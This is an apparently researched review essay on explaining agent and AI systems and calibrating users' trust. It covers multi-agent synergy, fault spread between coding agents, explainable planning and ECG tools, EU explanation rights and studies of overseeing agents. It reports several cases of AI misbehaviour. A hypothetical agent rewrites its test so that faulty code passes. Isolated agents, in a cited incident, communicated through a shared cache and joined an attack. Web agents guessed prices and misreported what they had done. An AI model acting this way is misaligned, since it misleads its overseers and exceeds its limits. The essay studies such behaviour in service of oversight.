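Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. The second added a persona with an occupation and personality, and the third also added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

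The measurements look for *synergy*, which is information that several sources provide only in combination. When two switches control a stair light, the position of one switch reveals nothing about whether the light is on, but the positions of both reveal it completely. One of Riedl's tests calculates

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

Here V_t is the group's error in round t, X_{k,t} is agent k's guess, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. S is positive if the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess provides separately. That sum counts information shared by several agents more than once, so S can be negative even when there is synergy. A second test checks for synergy in pairs of agents.

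Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data. One kind of shuffle mixes up the agents' identities. Another shifts each agent's guesses in time, which preserves that agent's habits but breaks their alignment with the other agents' guesses. This resembles removing an interaction, except that it changes only the record, not what the agents do.

In all three conditions, the groups taken together showed more synergy than the baselines. The evidence for any single group is weak, because only about 3.5% of the groups passed the first test at the 5% level, less than the 5% or so expected by chance. Personas made the differences in how the agents guessed more stable. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only when the agents were also told to think about the others, and even then no better than the best pair among the three. Riedl interprets this to mean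 that the agents aligned themselves with the shared feedback and did not form more complex arrangements.

The prompts changed how the groups coordinated, but the success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions. Groups with both high synergy and high redundancy (information that agents share) succeeded more often, though neither alone predicted success. Three other models, including Llama 70B, gave similar results, but the smaller Llama 8B mostly failed to coordinate. Riedl acknowledges that the study covers only one task and that measures limited to pairs miss synergy among larger groups.

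A follow-up paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), proposes a general rule that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the task's outcome. This criterion differs from weak emergence, which depends on whether a shortcut to the result exists. The paper draws on the 2025 experiment and reports no new experiments with groups of agents.

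Riedl and Rosas concede that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, or over what period. Researchers also define redundancy in several ways, based on requirements that cannot all be met at once, and the amount of synergy depends on the definition. Two investigators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same log. Riedl repeated the analysis with a second definition and got similar results, which reduces this concern. But an investigator can conclude from a positive score only that the combination of agents matters, and she still has to find the feedback.

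### Can faults spread between the changes of coding agents?

In *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, Russo (2026) argues that reviewing each agent's work separately is not enough when many agents write code for the same project. Russo draws on the theory of complex adaptive systems, whose parts change their behaviour in response to each other, and wants engineers to study the agents as a group.

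In a hypothetical billing program, one agent's change mistakenly excludes the last day of a billing period. A second agent, working on the same file, writes a function that counts the days in a period. Its test fails against the faulty code, so the agent makes the test pass by excluding the last day from its count too. March now has 30 days in both places, so undoing the first change no longer repairs the program.

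Russo models the spread like an epidemic. Two changes are in contention if they are open at the same time and modify a common file. Let k be the number of changes with which a given change is in contention, and q the probability that a fault passes from one change to another across such a link. A faulty change then infects on average

R = qκ, with κ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩

others, where the angle brackets denote averages. κ is the average number of further links a fault finds when it arrives at a change. If R exceeds 1, which happens when q is above 1/κ, the fault can keep spreading.

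How unevenly contention is spread matters more than its average level. If ten changes form a ring, each sharing a file with two neighbours, κ is 1. If one large change shares a file with each of nine others, the average k is slightly lower, 1.8 instead of 2, but κ is 4. In a large random network with this second mix of changes, a fault would keep spreading if it crossed more than a quarter of its links.

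Russo calculated these thresholds for 33,105 changes that coding agents had submitted to 2,731 public projects. Most projects had too little contention for the model to give a threshold. Among the 472 that had one, the median was 56%, meaning that faults in the median project would have to cross more than half of the links. But 13 busy projects had thresholds below 5%, and they accounted for 42.5% of all the changes. One company's agent wrote 95.9% of the changes in those 13 projects.

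These figures show where faults could spread, but not that any did. Nobody has measured q. In a pilot, Russo tried to replay 20 pairs of real changes with a planted fault and reconstructed 17 of them. None gave a valid measurement, because a replayed change cannot react to the fault as a live agent would. The thresholds also combine links from seven months of work. One change was in contention with 731 others over its lifetime, although no project ever had more than 139 changes open at once. In the project with the most contention, 96% of it involved documentation and automated-testing files, which may rarely pass on faults.

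Even a sudden rise in failures as more agents are added would not prove the model right, because overworked reviewers could produce the same pattern. Russo proposes comparing projects with similar review capacity but different contention. Failures in these projects should start to rise at different levels of activity if faults spread through shared files, but at the same level if reviewers are the bottleneck.

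Agents can do things together that nobody planned. Russo cites an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, which their operators had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared software cache. About 700 of the agents then joined an attack on an outside service. This is a good reason to study agents collectively, but Russo's model describes a different route of communication from the cache these agents used.

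The claim that engineers should look beyond individual changes is well founded, but the threshold model is still a hypothesis. It proposes a feedback to explain a pattern that nobody has yet observed in these projects. It also keeps q fixed, although agents may change how they respond, an adaptation that Russo considers important. Engineers could test the model directly by planting a fault, letting live agents work near it, removing the original, and checking whether copies remain.

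## Giving users an explanation they can check

Records, replays and simulations mainly help people who have the time and skill to investigate software. Delivery planners and cardiologists often have neither, but they know their own fields well. Guckert and colleagues want to use that knowledge, so both of their systems present results in terms of patterns these experts already look for, so that they can check the results themselves.

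### An archive of delivery plans

Parcel vans add to congestion and pollution in city centres. A company can reduce both if its vans leave parcels at micro-depots (lockers or containers near the centre) and couriers deliver them from there on foot, by cargo bike or in electric vehicles. A planner has to choose the depots and decide which courier serves which customers. This method is new, so her experience covers only part of the problem.

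The planning software uses an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. It starts from a single van tour of all the customers, built with the nearest-neighbour method. Each candidate plan is a list of instructions for changing that tour. For example, "5, 3, MD1, WALK" moves the three customers at positions 5, 6 and 7 from the tour to a walking courier based at depot MD1, which the van then visits once. The algorithm mutates and recombines these instructions.

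MAP-Elites returns an archive of good plans that differ from each other, rather than a single best plan. It grades each plan on emissions, distance, number of couriers and delivery time. Each measure has 20 grades, which gives 20^4 = 160,000 possible combinations, called bins. Each bin holds at most one plan. If a new plan belongs in an occupied bin, MAP-Elites keeps the cheaper one.

The software logs every change to the archive. This table shows seven of the 13 entries for the bin labelled 20:20:9:18, in the log's own units. All the plans in it use five couriers.

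| Time in the log | Bins of the parent plans | Cost | Emissions | Distance | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,704 | 12:4:9:11 and 12:12:4:17 | 977.11 | 45.48 | 21.25 | 11.66 |
| 5,779 | 17:16:9:19 and 19:20:7:9 | 930.21 | 48.15 | 21.04 | 12.11 |
| 17,036 | 20:20:9:18 | 922.01 | 42.59 | 21.14 | 10.55 |
| 50,723 | 11:16:9:18 and 12:8:7:11 | 919.24 | 40.92 | 21.10 | 10.61 |
| 55,009 | 11:10:9:5 and 19:17:7:15 | 881.60 | 48.70 | 21.15 | 11.41 |
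| 863,310 | 18:18:4:2 | 875.32 | 45.53 | 20.88 | 10.67 |
| 1,195,610 | 20:20:7:20 | 874.23 | 44.88 | 20.87 | 11.00 |

The table lists the plans that successively occupied one bin, not the stages in one plan's development. Only the plan logged at 17,036 descended from the one it replaced. All the others came from parents in other bins and entered this one because they belonged in it and cost less than its occupant. To retrace the final plan, someone would have to look up which plan was in bin 20:20:7:20 at the time, then find that plan's parents, and so on. The result would be a family tree of the kind that Guckert and colleagues consider too complicated to explain much.

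Guckert and colleagues stress this difference, but they seem to overlook it when they interpret the last row. Emissions fell slightly and delivery time rose, so they suppose that one delivery run switched to a cleaner, slower courier. But the plan in the row above was not the final plan's parent, so the difference between the two rows may not reflect any change the algorithm made. They intend to log the plans themselves, so that a planner can see on a map how two plans differ.

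The log also shows which plans the algorithm discarded. At 55,009, the cost fell from 919.24 to 881.60, but emissions rose from 40.92 to 48.70. The algorithm compares plans within a bin only by cost, so it removed the cleaner plan from the archive, which a planner who cares most about emissions would probably want to know.

### Browsing plans and writing down expectations

Even a well-sorted archive of 160,000 plans is too large to read, so a tool called ElVis draws each plan as a line that crosses four vertical axes, one for each characteristic. The planner marks a range on one or more axes, and the tool highlights only the plans within those ranges. If she asks for fewer couriers, she can see how much longer the deliveries would take. This helps her understand why a plan is good, but doesn't show how the algorithm found it.

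She can also write down what she expects of a good plan. The software encodes each plan as a line of text, such as VC1VC2VD1C3WC4WD3C5EC6E. The letter after each customer's number stands for a van (V), a walking courier (W) or an electric vehicle (E), and D1 and D3 are depots. An expectation becomes a regular expression, which is a pattern for searching text. Guckert and colleagues propose a confidence score, the percentage of the user's expectations that a plan meets. They do not work one out, but their three sample expectations can be applied to their sample plan:

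| Expectation | What the pattern looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A bike courier serves customer 2 | C2B | Not met, because the text has C2V |
| Customer 2 comes straight after customer 1 | C1, any letter, C2, any letter | Met by C1VC2V |
| Depot D2 is in use | D2 with no further digit after it | Not met, because only D1 and D3 appear |

The plan meets one of the planner's three expectations, so its score is 33%. If a bike courier served customer 2 instead of the van, the score would rise to 67%, even if the plan became more expensive. The score only measures how well the plan matches the planner's expectations, which may be wrong.

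For this reason, Guckert and colleagues advise caution about letting the score influence the search, since the algorithm might converge on plans that reflect the user's prejudices and miss the best ones. They also decided against turning expectations into fixed constraints, which could exclude unfamiliar solutions. Even if the score only sorts the finished archive, the user first sees the plans she agrees with, which is a milder form of the same problem. They suggest also showing her good plans that contradict one of her expectations. For example, if she believes customer 2 needs a bike courier, she may discover a low-emission plan in which somebody walks there.

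### Familiar patterns in a heart recording

Cardiologists look for patterns in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. They use it to detect conditions such as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that affects about 3% of Europeans and raises the risk of stroke. Many patients have no symptoms, so doctors need a simple way to screen for it.

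In a healthy ECG, the tall spikes called R peaks follow each other at nearly equal intervals. Guckert and colleagues wrote a database query that describes the shape of an R peak, finds every peak in a recording and calculates the intervals between them. The software marks in red each interval that differs from the average by more than one standard deviation. The doctor still has the complete ECG in its usual form and can check each marked interval by eye.

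A red mark does not mean that the heart is ill. If the software takes the standard deviation from the same recording, as the description suggests, the threshold depends on how much that patient's intervals vary. Suppose two hearts both have an average interval of 800 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 10 and 150 milliseconds. An interval of 815 milliseconds is marked in the steadier heart, while one of 900 is not marked in the other. The doctor therefore needs to know how widely the intervals vary as well as which ones are marked.

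The second tool is a neural network that detects scars in the heart muscle. Scars leave only scattered traces in an ECG, which even well-trained cardiologists may not see, so nobody can simply write a query for them. To explain the network's output, a method called layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from it and calculates how much each point of the ECG contributed. The software shows these contributions as a heat map, with yellow and red for points that support the prediction and blue for points that count against it.

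In the published example, the network correctly detected the disease. The heat map highlighted the R peaks and the T waves that follow them, whose height is known to change when the heart muscle is damaged. It also showed a blue area at the beginning of one channel, where the patient's breathing had changed the distance between the heart and the electrode. The network had treated this artefact as evidence against the disease. In a patient with fainter signs, the same mistake could cause it to miss a scar.

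The heat map only showed where to look, and recognising the problem required someone who knew how breathing distorts an ECG. An investigator could confirm the problem by removing the distortion and running the network again, but Guckert and colleagues do not report doing this.

### When a result breaks an expectation

Both cases fit a general framework in which each expert has a personal catalogue of patterns in her head. She can write some of them in a formal language, such as text patterns for plans or database queries for ECGs, so that her colleagues can discuss and test them. Guckert and colleagues borrow the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that new knowledge begins as a conjecture that has to survive tests. For example, if heat maps kept highlighting an unfamiliar feature in patients with scars, cardiologists could write a query for it, try it on other recordings and add it to the shared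 catalogue if the pattern held up there.

A result that breaks an expectation can lead to four outcomes. Take again the planner who wants vans to deliver whenever they pass a customer's door:

1. She finds another plan in the archive that meets her expectation.
2. She examines the surprising plan, accepts it and revises her expectation.
3. She finds that the software's objective leaves out something important, such as a customer who has to receive goods before noon, and developers correct it.
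4. She rejects the plan and stops trusting the system.

Guckert and colleagues call the first outcome the most desirable, because the archive makes it easy. That seems right only if the familiar plan is nearly as good. Otherwise the company pays more for a plan because it is familiar, and the planner learns nothing from the better one. The framework also does little to help her decide between the second and third outcomes. Comparing costs shows that the surprising plan is better by the software's measure, but she needs to question that measure.

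The framework's main weakness is that nobody has tested it with users. Guckert and colleagues only hypothesise that a planner's trust increases when a plan matches her expectations, and they leave studies with experts to future work. The patterns may also be hard to use, since few planners can write regular expressions. Guckert and colleagues suggest a graphical interface to help with this.

### Later work on explaining evolutionary search

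*Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization* (Stegherr, Heider and colleagues, 2026) reports what experts on five problems required, including the placement of fibre patches in composite parts and the analysis of PET scans. The experts on all five wanted explanations. In three cases they wanted to know how the search had reached its solution, and in four they wanted an explanation of the solution itself. The expert on a robot arm cared little about the process but wanted to know how much of the space of possible solutions the search had covered, because a search that had covered most of it could be trusted to have found a good solution.

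Five problems from one university are a small sample, and people can only ask for explanations they know about. Initially, none of the experts thought it relevant to analyse how quality varies across the possible solutions. Some became interested after the researchers explained what this analysis can reveal, but they wanted to see it applied to their own problem first.

Several existing techniques could meet these demands. A search trajectory network is a map of the places a search visited, with lines for its moves between them. Stegherr and colleagues explain that drawing several runs on the same map lets a reader see whether they took similar paths. *Explainable Benchmarking for Iterative Optimization Heuristics* (2024) describes a second method that applies principal component analysis (a way of reducing many variables to a few) to the solutions and identifies the features common in each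 generation.

Other techniques explain the result. *Towards Explainable Metaheuristic* (2022) trains a simpler model to predict a solution's quality and uses it to find which variables matter most. One can also calculate how far a variable can change without affecting the result. For example, a planner might learn that a courier can leave at any time between 9:00 and 9:20 at the same cost. The planner can easily check this by changing the departure time and recalculating.

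*Towards Explainable Metaheuristic* also describes "innovization", which looks for principles that many of the best solutions share. This would complement Guckert's text patterns well. The planner uses the patterns to write down what she expects of good plans, and innovization could show her what good plans actually have in common, such as walking couriers in the pedestrian zone.

As far as Stegherr and colleagues know, nobody has used the techniques they list on complex real-world problems. They add that researchers still need to find out which explanations help an expert on the problem rather than an expert on the algorithm.

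### Systems that explain themselves

With all of these tools, the user has to go looking for an explanation. Some researchers want the system to notice when she needs one. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a four-step loop called MAB-EX, for monitor, analyse, build and explain. In their example, a driver approaches roadworks that block the opposite lane. The road ahead looks free, but the car's display tells the driver to stop. The loop works as follows:

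1. *Monitor.* The software records the car's lane and the answer from the controller that regulates traffic past the roadworks.
2. *Analyse.* It decides whether the situation needs an explanation. Here, a refusal to a car in the free lane always does. In other systems, the trigger could be a user's question or unusual behaviour.
3. *Build.* It finds the causes in an explanation model, which describes how events lead to the system's reactions.
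4. *Explain.* It puts the causes into a form that suits the recipient. The driver reads that cars are coming through from the other side and that a priority vehicle has registered to pass.

The driver can check at least the first reason when the other cars appear. An engineer investigating the same refusal would need more technical detail, so the software also keeps a model of each type of recipient. If the system does something that the explanation model doesn't cover, a learning component can add it to the model, perhaps with experts' help, and explain it next time.

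Blumreiter and colleagues consider the third step the hardest and describe two ways to do it. In the simpler one, designers draw a tree with "vehicle stops" at the top and the possible reasons below. Each reason comes with a sentence and a condition the software can test. A tree requires few changes to the system, but it covers only the situations its designers foresaw.

The alternative is a set of rules that a computer can run. Under one rule, ordinary cars may not enter when a priority vehicle has registered. Under another, emergency vehicles have priority. Each rule has a sentence explaining it. If the driver asks why a priority vehicle is registered, the software searches the past states for the event that made this true and finds that an emergency vehicle had registered. The software could also run the rules forward to estimate when the driver may pass.

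An explanation model is separate from the system it explains, so it can be wrong even when its answers sound convincing. Blumreiter and colleagues mention that the rules in such a model could also serve as the system's program, which would largely remove this risk. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) develops a way to derive explanation models from a system's specification, and points out that a MAB-EX layer can be added to an existing system. But a specification describes what engineers intended, so if the running system has a fault, an explanation model derived this way might explain what the system should have done rather than what it did.

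For a system with many components, one large explanation model is hard to maintain. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) describes a modular design by Houzé and colleagues, who tried it in a smart home. Each observable component has its own local explainer, and a central program called Spotlight combines their reports. If a resident asks why the living room is cold, the heating's explainer might report that the heating switched off because a window was open, and the window's explainer that the window opened because the air was stale. Spotlight joins the two reports into one answer. If the resident buys a new heating system, only its local explainer has to change. A failure like the loss of DynamoDB's addresses would be harder to explain this way, because each program followed its own instructions and the failure came from their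 timing.

### Different levels for developers and users

Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, start from one log and turn it into several accounts for different readers. Their agents follow the BDI model, in which an agent acts on beliefs about the world, desires (what it wants to achieve) and intentions (what it has decided to do). The example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner but has to observe a daily limit. One evening it refuses. The framework provides for three accounts:

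| Reader | Account of the refusal |
|---|---|
| End user | The robot refused because the request exceeded the daily limit |
| Designer | The robot could not achieve the goal that the owner has a beer, so it formed an intention to deal with the failure, using the plan "too_much_beer" |
| Developer | The message arrived, the program created a goal, listed the available plans, selected one, composed a text and sent it |

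Each level has its own events and its own rules for which events explain others. A mapping links every event at a higher level to at least one event at the level below. If one event explains another at the higher level, the corresponding events below must be related in the same way. A user can therefore stay at her own level, and a developer can trace a doubtful statement down to the log.

The example shows why someone may need more detail than the explanation gives. The robot tells its owner that the health department does not allow more than 10 beers a day. But in the printed program, the robot refuses only if the owner has already drunk more than 10, so it serves an eleventh. The explanation gives the correct rule but misdescribes what the program does. The owner could discover this by counting bottles, and a developer by reading the condition in the code.

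The accounts can make faults easier for developers to find. Yan and colleagues deleted the line that makes the robot note that new beer has arrived. The robot then ordered beer again after every delivery, and the ordinary program output did not show why. The developer's account showed that the robot had selected the plan for an empty fridge, which points to the missing line. In another test, the robot tried to take a beer without opening the fridge. The account showed that this action had failed, but not that the fridge was closed.

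The prototype produces accounts only for designers and developers. To produce an account for end users, someone would first have to define which events matter in each application and what causes them. The prototype also cannot explain why an agent did *not* do something, which users often ask. Yan and colleagues have not tested it with users.

Accounts may not need to be presented differently to different people. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a user study of a related search method called Bayesian optimisation, reports that explanations matter but their format does not. However, Yan and colleagues' levels differ in content as well as format.

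### How far the field has come

Beyer and colleagues searched four digital libraries in April 2025 for work on systems that explain themselves. They found 507 publications and kept 105 after reading them. They define such a system as one that generates and outputs explanations of its behaviour while in operation, and they require an explanation to include the behaviour, at least one reason for it and the important circumstances. Only 24 of the 105 studies met this definition. A heat map or a list of the most influential inputs did not count as an explanation, because the reader still has to work out what connects the inputs to the result. Guckert's heat map is useful, but it would not qualify as an explanation by this standard.

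The review grades the 24 on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, users can access an explanation. At level 2, the system itself detects when its behaviour needs explaining. Level 3 requires explanations that suit different audiences, level 4 requires explanations that adapt to the individual or answer follow-up questions, and level 5 requires explanations that cover all past, future and hypothetical behaviour.

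None of the working systems in the review goes beyond level 2. Beyer and colleagues describe most of the field as conceptual, and their table lists 11 of the 24 as concepts or theories, including everything above level 2. Of the other 13, eight are at level 1, and only the five at level 2 decide for themselves when to explain something.

The search may have missed relevant papers, because it required words such as "self-explaining" or "self-diagnosis". Yan's paper had already appeared but is not among the 24. It would probably have reached only level 1, since its prototype works on logs after a run and responds only when a user asks a question.

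The field also has no standard way to evaluate explanations. Researchers choose measures that suit their own system, such as readability, completeness or faithfulness to what the system did. The most direct test is to compare how well people do a task with and without explanations, but it is expensive, so many researchers calculate a score instead. None of the 24 studies tested whether an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly. Until researchers agree on common tests, nobody can say whether Spotlight's explanations are better than those of a causal tree.

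### What the law entitles people to

EU law gives people a right to an explanation when they cannot get a phone contract or a loan because of an automated score. They do not have the choice that users of a planning tool have, which is to ask for a better explanation or stop using the tool.

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information" about significant decisions that software makes about them without human involvement. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice's judgment in case C-203/22, describes how a dispute over this phrase arose. A phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight and that trade secrets protected the rest. An Austrian court decided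 that this was not enough for CK to understand her score.

When CK tried to enforce that decision, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also list other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

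The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 15 to mean that CK may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", as quoted by datenschutz notizen. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises this as a duty to explain the procedure instead of disclosing the algorithm. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that considers part of the information a trade secret must tell an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

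CK could make this demand of Dun & Bradstreet even though it was the phone operator that had refused the contract. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision under a 2023 ruling if another company "draws strongly" on it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. Other laws can restrict this right, and it applies only where no other EU law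 already provides it. The consumer federation BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, a purpose not stated in the article.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but that page predates the amendments that postponed the logging duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may be unchanged. However, it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which the same amendments postponed. Neither of Guckert's systems is likely to be covered, because the article applies only to systems listed in Annex III.

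A trace alone would probably satisfy neither law. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and sends the applicant 400 log entries. The entries may record everything the scoring program did, but they are neither concise nor intelligible to her. They may also omit what a clerk did with the score, which Article 86 could require the bank to explain. A better answer might read: "Your score was 540 and we require 600. We recorded missed payments in March and April, and without them you would have reached 610. A clerk reviewed the score and followed it." The applicant can check her bank statements and object if she made the payments.

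The bank still needs the trace to write that answer. The Court asks for the procedure "actually applied", and a general description of the scoring method would not show that the program had counted two payments wrongly. The trace does not contain the figure of 610, so the bank has to recalculate the score without the missed payments. If it kept neither the inputs nor the version of the program it used, it can only guess that score.

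## Judging whether users' trust fits the system

An accurate explanation can still leave its reader trusting a system too much or too little. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) trace this idea to research on automation in the 1980s and 1990s. At the time, some people followed clearly wrong computer advice, while some operators ignored correct information from their control systems.

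When a system's steps aren't fixed in advance, users have particular reasons to distrust it. The refund shop might refund one leaking kettle and refuse another bought on the same day because its reader kept the delivery date in only one case. This looks arbitrary to the customers. If a clerk runs the refused case again and the shop now grants the refund, both answers look like luck. If nobody can find the component that caused the mistake, the clerk has grounds to doubt all of them, including those that work.

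Past experience is also a weaker guide to systems that reorganise themselves while running. Steghöfer, Kiefhaber and colleagues (2010) discuss such systems in *Trustworthy organic computing systems* and note that trust usually builds on a history of encounters. If a system replaces some of its components after giving fifty good results, those results are only limited evidence about the next one.

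Users have to notice these problems before they lose trust, though, and someone who runs a case only once never sees a conflicting second result. Even visible inconsistency may not reduce their trust. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which people who looked up information with ChatGPT reported more trust than people who used Google, despite getting inconsistent answers. The same system can therefore also cause the opposite error, where users accept results without scrutiny.

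### Counting the errors that users accept

Researchers call it over-reliance when a user accepts a wrong result, and under-reliance when she rejects a right one. To measure both, someone has to know which results were right. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 cases right, and we compare two users with a third who accepts everything:

| | First user | Second user | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
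| Right results accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
| Wrong results accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| All results accepted | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 16% | 10% | 20% |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 82 | 84 | 80 |

The first user's overall acceptance rate of 90% doesn't show that she accepts 70% of the errors. She makes only two more correct decisions than she would by accepting everything. The second user catches six more errors than the first and needlessly rejects four more right results. This is an improvement unless a needless rejection does more than one and a half times as much harm as an accepted error. For a cardiologist, missing a scar is usually worse than taking a second look at a healthy heart.

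The second user accepts 80% of the results from a system that is right 80% of the time, but this match doesn't show that the user can tell right results from wrong ones. Someone who accepted 80 results at random would take about 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong results is more informative. It is 25 percentage points for the first user, 50 for the second, and zero on average for someone who chooses at random.

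Twenty errors is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the share of errors that the first user accepts runs from about 48% to 85%, and the second user's runs from about 22% to 61%. A company that wants to compare individual users needs more cases, and it can add some with known errors.

There is no single correct delivery plan, but a company can still test whether the human planner rejects plans with a deliberate error, such as a courier who has to be in two places at once. The company would need this test even if Guckert and colleagues are right that plans matching her expectations increase her trust, because the extra trust might be misplaced.

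### Showing users the trace

Several recent studies tested whether people judge an agent's result better when they can see how the agent worked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and shows its user a description of every action, with screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company took part in each study.

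In the first study, participants supervised the agent as it worked. One task was to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

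In the second study, participants judged finished runs using one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's actions in order, a short text that linked its statements to screenshots, or a checklist showing which task requirements the agent had met and which assumptions it had made. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may account for part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart mainly shows the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

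The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked the checklist to the full trace. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with each display, two of them right and two wrong. The counts in this table follow from the published averages:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
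| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants rejected fewer correct answers. They accepted as many wrong answers as before, and with more confidence. The study is small, so the true effect on confidence could be anything from negligible to very large.

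Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to this false confidence. They wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a check mark. A real system that generated its checklist from the agent's statements would have the same weakness.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, report better results with a different kind of graph. Their program, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a graph in which users can open any step, read its inputs and outputs, and rerun it. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed tasks such as screening job applications and sorting news articles. They understood the runs better and found more errors with the graph than without it. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence.

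All the runs chosen for review contained an error, made either by the agent or by the person who wrote the prompt. The study therefore measures calibration only on runs with errors, where a user who had become suspicious of everything would also have done well.

The two studies also differ in ways that may explain why one flowchart seemed to help and the other didn't. Trace2Flow shows the data that passed between steps, while the flowchart in the earlier study showed actions and screenshots. Participants in the earlier study could always open the full trace, whichever summary they had, but participants in Wu's study had only the chat, with its list of completed steps and final result, when they worked without the diagram.

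*XAgen* (2025) describes a tool for debugging teams of agents. Participants liked its flowchart of the log best, and several also valued a language-model judge that pointed to the agent responsible for an error. Some copied the judge's reasons into their new prompts. Such judges often name the wrong step, so users' trust in the judge also needs checking. The participants' preference for the flowchart is also weak evidence that it helped them, because participants in the study with three summaries preferred the ordinary display least but ranked it first for helping them check an answer.

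### Reasons that persuade people of wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people judged more answers correct when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong (the fourth row of the table of three users). This measure can mislead on its own because it doesn't reflect how many answers people accept. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 64.5% of the answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong. People who saw a summary of the reasoning accepted 58.5%, and 43.6% of those were wrong. False trust was slightly lower with the full reasoning, but those readers accepted wrong answers in about 27.0% of all cases, compared with 25.5% for readers of the summary.

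The form of an explanation can also affect how often people follow wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Written reasoning made people significantly more likely to follow the wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. Expertise helped, but tutors who saw both were still wrong in 72% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 84% for online participants.

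Explanations seem to do less harm when they give people reasons to doubt the answer. In the study of false trust, the rate of false trust was lowest when participants saw arguments both for and against an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think critically about an AI's plan for a writing task. People who examined the plan's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered "what if" questions missed the most. That difference was modest, and no other difference between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

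Listing an agent's assumptions is promising because it reveals choices that a plausible account of the process can hide. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent usually assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents could get a different price, and only two of the twelve participants noticed.

### One faulty part among several

A user who learns that one component is unreliable should trust that component less and keep her trust in the others. Psychologists call this component-specific trust. They call it system-wide trust when she treats all the components as one unit, so that her distrust of the faulty one spreads to the rest.

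Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had an automated aid that reported failures, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to form a single impression of how reliable the whole system was rather than judge each aid separately.

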